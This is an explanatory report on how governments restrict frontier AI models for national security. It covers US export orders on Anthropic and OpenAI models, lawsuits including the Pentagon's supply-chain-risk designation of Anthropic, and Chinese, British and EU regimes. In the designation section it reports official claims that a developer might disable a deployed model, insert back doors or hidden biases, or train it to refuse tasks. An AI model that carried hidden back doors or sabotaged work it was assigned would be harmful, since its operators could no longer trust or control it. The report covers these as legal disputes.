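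The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Several facts support this account. OpenAI agreed to take part a week before Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models, so it cannot have originally agreed out of fear of the same treatment. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative. Companies also have commercial reasons to please the government, which is a large customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June Trump told the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

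The GPT-5.6 launch is the hardest case for the White House to explain. OpenAI wanted an open launch, but when officials asked, it agreed to serve only customers they had approved until the officials were satisfied. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The decision probably did not rest entirely with OpenAI.

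| Model | What the government did | Who chose the first users | Public evidence of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed a licence requirement after launch | Anthropic at first, then Lutnick for Mythos 5 | An order that threatened criminal penalties |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | The administration approved OpenAI's customers | OpenAI changed its plans; reported warning against an unapproved launch |
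| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model | OpenAI began with businesses; any official role is unclear | None; Altman called the review voluntary |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Received early access | Google, through Fairwind; any official role is unclear | None; Google called the access voluntary |

The last two launches may show that the administration became less intrusive once it had a framework, or that the companies learned what officials expect and planned their launches accordingly. A company that fears an export control will usually comply before officials mention one, so smooth cooperation is poor evidence that the company felt free to refuse.

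The White House's account would be much more convincing if a developer declined the review, or launched against official advice, and the government did nothing. No such case appears to be public. The closest was in the spring, when Anthropic decided to give Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved, and officials considered export controls in response. That suggests compulsion, although officials had a specific security concern about one recipient and were not simply punishing disobedience.

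A congressional committee could ask OpenAI and the White House for their messages from the week of 24 June, to see how the requests were worded and whether anyone mentioned export controls, government contracts or any other penalty. It could also ask whether officials rejected any customers OpenAI proposed, and whether the company ever overruled those officials. Some evidence is already public. Kessler, when he reminded companies of BIS's "tools" in July, and Michael, when he made his threat in October, both described a penalty for declining something that the order calls voluntary.

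The critics are therefore right about GPT-5.6, where the government's request worked much like a licence requirement. Based on what is publicly known, their case is weaker for Astra and Argon. The word "licensing" may also make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a chip export licence gets a timetable, reasons for a refusal and a chance to respond. The order does not guarantee a developer any of these when officials want to delay a launch.

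## Can a court overturn a national-security decision about AI?

A company can sue if it thinks officials have restricted its AI model unlawfully. It has a reasonable chance of winning if they lacked the legal power to act, gave it no fair hearing or punished it for its opinions, but very little chance if its only complaint is that they overestimated the danger.

Judges defer to the government on national security partly because officials have secret intelligence and specialist staff that courts lack. The Constitution also gives elected politicians most of the power over war and foreign affairs. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against the federal government, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single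 private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

### What ECRA leaves to the courts

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish draft rules and consider comments. It also lets courts strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. In section 4821 of ECRA, Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of the APA, apart from the procedure for penalties. An exporter therefore can't win a case merely by showing that BIS never explained why it set its ceiling for China at 21,000 TPP.

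The exporter can still claim that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims. Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims.

Claims that BIS exceeded its powers are hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected one from Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Because the APA did not apply, the company had to show that BIS had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. Under that test, a challenge to the June 2026 directive could fail even if the judge doubted that online use of Fable 5 was an export, because BIS can at least argue that it was. Lutnick's use of interim controls may be easier to challenge, because if officials had not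 identified the technology first, he broke a specific requirement.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) may help challengers. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court based its decision on the APA, and Congress exempted export controls from one of the sections it relied on. The government can therefore argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply to ECRA. A challenger could answer that judges interpreted statutes independently long before the APA.

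Even if *Loper Bright* applies, it lets judges decide only some questions independently. A judge could decide what "export" means, but when Congress leaves a judgement to officials, courts must respect that choice. Whether a model is "essential to the national security of the United States" looks like such a judgement, so the case does little to limit open-ended tests.

### The right to see the evidence

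*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) gives companies a modest right to see the government's evidence. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the bar did not cover a due-process claim. It ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but it did not review whether the wind farms were a security risk.

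On the same principle, Anthropic could have asked for the unclassified parts of the government's evaluation of Fable 5. A win would have given it documents and a chance to reply, after which Lutnick could have issued the same order again. The government could also have used two defences:

- **No protected property.** Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could point instead to its existing contracts and to its foreign engineers inside the United States.
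- **Urgency.** In an emergency, officials may act first and hear the company afterwards. This defence would be weaker for a restriction that lasted months.

### Is an AI model speech?

In the 1990s two academics used the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, to challenge export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as national security and foreign policy, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the opinion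 is not binding precedent. In the other academic's case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may regulate what code does.

Mark and Scher conclude from this history that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A programmer could learn how Snuffle worked by reading its code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights. A model's answers are closer to ordinary speech, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model. Users may have the better claim, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, even from abroad.

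If a court did treat a model as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publishing research, which is lawful only against a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat, from an administrative licensing system. They expect courts to allow such a system for models if it has good procedural safeguards and Congress authorises it in a new statute. The June letter met neither condition. It set no deadline for a decision, and ECRA exempts licensing from ordinary review, much like the system the *Bernstein* panel rejected.

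*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that the government can win even when speech is at stake. Congress had passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent sold the app. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech but upheld it unanimously. The Court asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it burdened substantially more speech than necessary. The justices accepted the government's judgement that China could use data on some 170 million Americans for spying, without proof that China had done so.

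The government could make a similar argument about Fable 5, because keeping hacking tools from foreign spies is an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions. But the justices were reviewing an act of Congress with a long public record, whereas Lutnick issued his order in a secret letter and published no evaluation. The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company could have vetted, so it may have been broader than necessary.

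### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June 2026, 11 days after Lutnick's letter. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

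Legion's strongest argument is that online access is not an export under ECRA, since Harvard Law Review also doubts that it is. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which are exempt under the emergency powers act. But Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no equivalent exemption, so this second argument may be irrelevant unless the government resorts to its sanctions powers.

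The government could also question whether Legion was the right company to bring the suit. On paper, the order restricted only foreigners, and Anthropic, not the government, switched the model off for Americans. Legion could answer that the shutdown was a predictable result of an order that took effect immediately.

Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week after Legion sued. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

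### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The courts have said much more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. ECRA's exemption does not apply there because the dispute concerns what the government buys. The dispute is still the best evidence of how judges treat national-security decisions against AI companies.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under an Anthropic policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree.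 If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of an American company. Formal notices under two procurement statutes followed in March, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

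| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
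| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| When was Anthropic entitled to a hearing? | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |

Under both statutes, the Secretary must also find that the step is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

#### The government's reasons

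The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who later became a leader of the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also said that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. In his view, the company became a greater risk when it began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

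In the California case, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. It backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust Anthropic.

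#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin compared the government's reasons with its behaviour rather than trying to assess the military risk herself. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael told the company by email that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. She found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

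Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without raising any security concerns.

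Congress tried to keep some of these disputes out of court. When the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a designation under section 3252, the statute bars any federal court from reviewing action taken "under such authority". Lin ruled despite this bar, and Lawfare argues that the phrase may protect only the decision to withhold information.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he accepted Lin's finding of no hostile motive as reasonable under section 3252 but considered motive irrelevant under section 4713. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably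 feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from performing national-security tasks.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. Katsas replied that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. He also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely without reviewing each use.

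Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because the words around it describe sabotage and malice. She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Her warning is especially relevant to AI because the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The Secretary would still have to find that a designation was necessary for national security, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that judges will seldom reject such a finding.

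#### Why the courts disagreed about speech

The courts disagreed about "supply-chain risk" because the statutes are worded differently, but they disagreed about retaliation even though they were applying the same Constitution to much the same events. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during the company's years of advocacy for AI safety and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views. Lin thought officials had negotiated in private while preparing a public punishment.

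Good evidence supports both conclusions. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation to a contract term, which supports Katsas's conclusion. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that made the company a greater risk, which is unusually direct evidence for Lin's. Without that passage, Anthropic would have found retaliation harder to prove, so officials may write more cautious memos in future.

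#### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. The company argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

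Judge Lin's ruling in California rejected Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

For export restrictions on models, the D.C. Circuit's view will probably matter more than Lin's. That court would hear any appeal in Legion's case, and its panels must follow the September ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. A company facing an export restriction also couldn't use the APA, which gave Anthropic some of its successful claims in California. The company could still claim retaliation, because ECRA does not exempt officials from the First Amendment, but it would need evidence of motive. Lin had a memo and two social media posts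 that attacked Anthropic's views, while Lutnick's June letter contained nothing comparable.

### National security at the World Trade Organization

Governments can also challenge each other's trade restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most limits on exports of goods. But Article XXI lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action falls into one of three categories:

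- it relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment;
- the country takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

For decades the United States has argued that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the country concerned. A WTO panel rejected this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. A country may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

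In 2022 other panels found that tensions over steel and aluminium were not serious enough to justify American tariffs under Article XXI. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the US government was blocking new appointments. The rulings therefore never took effect.

China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. If a panel followed the Russian case, the United States could argue that it was keeping the chips from China's armed forces, and the connection would be plausible. A worldwide restriction on a model is harder to defend, since the United States has no emergency with Britain or Japan. It could reply that the emergency is with China and that Chinese agents can open accounts anywhere. Online access is probably a service, which falls under a separate agreement with a nearly identical exception.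 Even a victory would not restore anyone's access, because the WTO can only authorise the winning country to retaliate.

### Restrictions that end before a judgment

The June restriction lasted 18 days. In Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon, which moved quickly for a lawsuit, Lin took 17 days to issue a preliminary injunction and 171 to reach her main ruling. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days. If Anthropic had sued on the day Lutnick's letter arrived and a judge had acted as fast as Lin did, the injunction would have come one day before he withdrew the restriction.

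Once a restriction ends, a court will usually dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to decide. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a case about the No Fly List, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a lawsuit merely by dropping the challenged action, unless it shows that it is unlikely to repeat it. Courts can also hear disputes that end too quickly to be litigated but are likely to recur for the same party. Legion could cite Kessler's statement in July that BIS had "tools" to restrict models. Just Security also suggested in June that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce might have no option but more one-off private orders. Legion would still have to show that the next order was likely to affect it.

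Informal requests are even harder to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against a company's business partners to suppress speech, so a "voluntary" request can be unlawful if a threat backs it. But a plaintiff has to prove the threat, and the company that received it may not want to accuse a regulator it will need again for its next model. OpenAI had agreed to the 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6, so a judge would first have had to decide whether the government had issued any order to review.

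## How do China, the United Kingdom and the European Union apply such tests?

Governments outside the United States also restrict AI on security grounds, but mostly at stages other than a model's launch. In its most prominent decision, China undid the sale of an AI company. Britain examines who buys companies and technology. The European Union leaves national security to its member states and regulates the strongest models under a separate test.

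### China's export control law

China's main statute is the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which covers goods, technologies and services. Its stated purpose is "safeguarding national security and interest", but it defines neither term. An American official needs a security or foreign-policy reason to restrict an export under ECRA, whereas in China the national interest is enough. Chinese officials therefore have less need to present economic or diplomatic aims as security aims.

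In January 2026, China tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) said the decision was meant to protect "national security and interests". It cited a diplomatic grievance as background, saying that Japan's leader had hinted at armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait.

Chinese officials reviewing a licence application must consider national security and interest, the item's sensitivity, destination and user, and the exporter's record, among other factors. The law lists national security and interest first but does not rank the factors. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter that the item may endanger "national security or interest", much like an American "is informed" letter. To control an unlisted item temporarily for all exporters, they need approval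 from the State Council, China's cabinet, and must announce the decision. They must reassess the control after at most two years.

In China, an exporter who is refused a licence can ask officials to reconsider. The National People's Congress made their decision on that request final, so the exporter cannot take the refusal to court.

### The catalogue of restricted technologies

China also controls exports through a catalogue of technologies under its foreign trade law. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence to export those listed as restricted. Officials added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The catalogue still had no entry for large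 language models or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and training methods, would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

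- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top 10.

A developer can check the first two conditions against its own records. The third is much closer to an open-ended test, because the draft does not name a ranking body and accepts rankings on several measures, such as overall performance, usage and training efficiency. A model could also enter or leave the top 10 because of what its rivals do.

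No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. But four recent models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, so the parameter threshold matters most for now. A developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the American thresholds.

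The draft also restricts model exports based on training data. Companies could not export a model trained on the state's "core data", and would need a licence for one trained on "important data". They would be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and they met conditions on security and on what the model reproduces. In a training set of 20 trillion words, that would allow 20 billion words of important data. China's internet regulator defines "important data" broadly, roughly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

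A Commerce Ministry spokesperson justified the controls to the state news agency Xinhua by saying that some of the technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code, could help attackers break into critical infrastructure and defence systems (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). This security reason does not obviously explain why a general-purpose model should need a licence once it has 2 trillion parameters. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. ChinaTalk quotes President Xi as saying in 2020 that such protection "weighs on national security", a position close to the American argument that technological leadership is a form of security.

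The ministry also explained that sharing a model would count as an export if it moved restricted technology from China to another country.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export; needs a licence |
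| Installs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export; can qualify for automatic approval |
| Publishes the weights | Export; can qualify for automatic approval |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under these rules, a hospital in Munich could use a Chinese model online without this counting as an export. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 left it unclear whether such use of American companies' models counts as one. A developer would still have to apply before publishing a new model's weights, so officials would at least know about the release in advance.

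The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but its registration requirement had applied since 16 October. A company must register with the ministry before it sells any of the 40 technologies abroad, licenses them to a foreign user or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and links the foreign-control trigger to the Manus case.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

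Manus makes an AI agent. Its founders started the company in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and dissolved the original Chinese company. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

The Commerce Ministry announced a review of the purchase on 8 January 2026. It planned to check whether the deal complied with the laws on export control, technology exports and outbound investment, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

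In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke it, under a law that the ministry had not mentioned in January. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in a single sentence.

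That office sits within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, which leads it together with the Commerce Ministry. Its powers come from the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021 (the text is in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*). The office reviews whether a foreign investment "affects or may affect national security". The Measures do not define national security, but they list sensitive fields such as defence, "important information technology" and "key technologies".

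The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review. These total 105 working days, or about five months. The office can extend the last stage in special circumstances, and the Measures set no maximum for the extension. China announced the Manus decision 109 calendar days after the ministry's first statement but did not disclose when the formal review began.

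Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains why officials probably used investment review instead of export control. The export-control catalogue did not cover AI agents, so officials would have had trouble naming a technology that Manus had exported illegally. Export controls also gave them no power to reverse a completed sale. The investment test was general enough to avoid both problems.

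China's decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus raised a question of jurisdiction, since the Measures cover investment "within the territory" of China and Manus was by then a Singaporean business. Morgan Lewis concludes that officials gave more weight to where Manus's engineers had developed the technology than to where the company was based. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) adds that officials probably worried about Chinese data and talent and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape regulation. Both accounts are plausible, but they are lawyers' inferences. The NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China makes such decisions in accordance with its laws.

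Some observers saw another possible motive, because Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before the summit, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The same person doubted that anyone could undo the purchase, since Meta had already built Manus into its products.

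Meta undid its acquisition of Manus. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out the product, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 1 September Manus announced it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. China could enforce an order against a company in Singapore partly because the people and businesses involved still had ties to China.

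### Nvidia purchases and registration inside China

Chinese officials have also influenced what AI companies buy without relying on a published test. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By the time Beijing let in a limited number of H200s in 2026, companies were already waiting for official approval before importing such chips, even though no published Chinese law prohibited them.

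Outsiders find such pressure hard to verify. After the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that regulators planned to ask technology firms to turn down American capital. According to Deng, an NDRC spokesperson replied that the agency had "never required" firms to refuse foreign investment. That denial would still be accurate if officials had only recommended doing so.

Since 2023, China has separately required any company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials use this system largely to control what chatbots tell people inside China. A company that only sells its model weights to a foreign customer does not need this registration but may need to register the export with the Commerce Ministry.

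### The United Kingdom

Britain's main security test for AI concerns ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can "call in" a purchase for full assessment if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, "a risk to national security". The minister sits in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

Parliament deliberately left "national security" undefined, but it required the government to publish a statement on how it expects to use the power. Under that statement, the government considers what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer would gain. For example, a bakery would raise little concern as a target, even if the buyer were a hostile state. If an allied pension fund bought a small stake in a chip maker, there would be little concern about the buyer or its level of control.

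Buyers must notify the UK government before they take more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive sectors. The original list had 17, including computing hardware and AI. The AI entry covered only work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics and on cyber security. A buyer could therefore usually tell whether it had to notify the government, but not whether the minister would approve the purchase.

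Most purchases go through. The government's annual report for the year to March 2025 recorded 1,143 notifications, 56 call-ins and 17 final orders. Sixteen orders let the purchase stand with conditions. The remaining order required a Chinese-owned buyer to sell its stake in FTDI, a Scottish chip designer.

In July 2021, before the Act was in force, Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, took full control of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales. The Act covers deals made after November 2020, so the government was able to call this one in on 25 May 2022. On 16 November, 175 days later, it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory.

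The government published two reasons. It feared that Nexperia might restart work at the site on compound semiconductors, a specialised chip material, in a way that would undermine British capabilities. It also thought the location could give the company access to the expertise of other chip firms in South Wales. Nexperia objected that it had offered remedies and that officials had not discussed them properly. It sold the factory to the American company Vishay for $177 million in a deal that closed in March 2024.

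The Act also covers the sale or licensing of source code, algorithms and software. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could probably also block a British developer from selling a model's weights to a foreign buyer.

No British law requires a developer to get a licence or other government approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement, and its access to American models has depended on the US government.

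### The European Union's two tests

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission, the EU's executive, cannot block a model solely because it threatens France's security. The EU controls AI through two laws with different purposes.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation (2021/821) contains a common list of items that need a licence to leave the EU, but national authorities decide on the licences. Article 9 lets a member state restrict exports of items that are not on the list for "reasons of public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism", or to protect human rights.

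The regulation does not define public security. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in *Werner*, a 1995 case about a German company that wanted to export an industrial oven to Libya. The Court held that public security includes a country's external security, which a serious disturbance to its foreign relations can affect. An EU member state can therefore cite some foreign-policy concerns as security grounds for restricting exports, although a court can review whether the restriction is proportionate.

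The Netherlands used Article 9 to control lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and are essential for making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines. In March 2023 the trade minister told parliament that the government would restrict some of them for reasons of national and international security. She said the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The government published the rule with technical specifications in June, and it took effect on 1 September. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked its licence to ship two models, which affected a small number of customers in China. The government extended the controls to older machines in September 2024.

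An exporter could tell from the specifications whether its machine needed a licence, but Dutch officials decided whether to grant one. The minister's third aim is the hardest to connect to public security.

The second law is the AI Act of 2024. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but regulates the strongest general-purpose models based on whether they pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. These effects must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

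To make this broad definition easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft catalogue, so China's largest models would exceed the EU threshold but not China's.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can reject that argument, and can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it used less computation than the threshold. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but they do not need permission to launch them.

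Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so;
- ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk;
- ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

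No decision by the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model under these powers appears to be public.

### Definitions, reasons, deadlines and appeals

| | Is the main term defined? | Published reasons | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, export control law | No | Sometimes, for general measures | Left to other regulations | To officials, whose decision is final |
| China, investment review | No | None for Manus | 105 working days, which officials can extend | None; decisions are final by law |
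| UK, investment review | No, but the government publishes the factors it considers | A short summary with each final order | 30 working days to screen, then 30 to assess, plus 45 if needed; longer by agreement | Judicial review, normally within 28 days |
| EU, dual-use regulation | No, but courts have interpreted it | Varies by country | Set by each country | National courts |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, with a computing threshold | The Commission must give reasons for its decisions | None for an evaluation | EU courts |

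The British government gave only a few lines of reasons for the Newport order, but Nexperia could dispute them. Meta had no comparable reasons to dispute, even if a Chinese court had been willing to hear a challenge.

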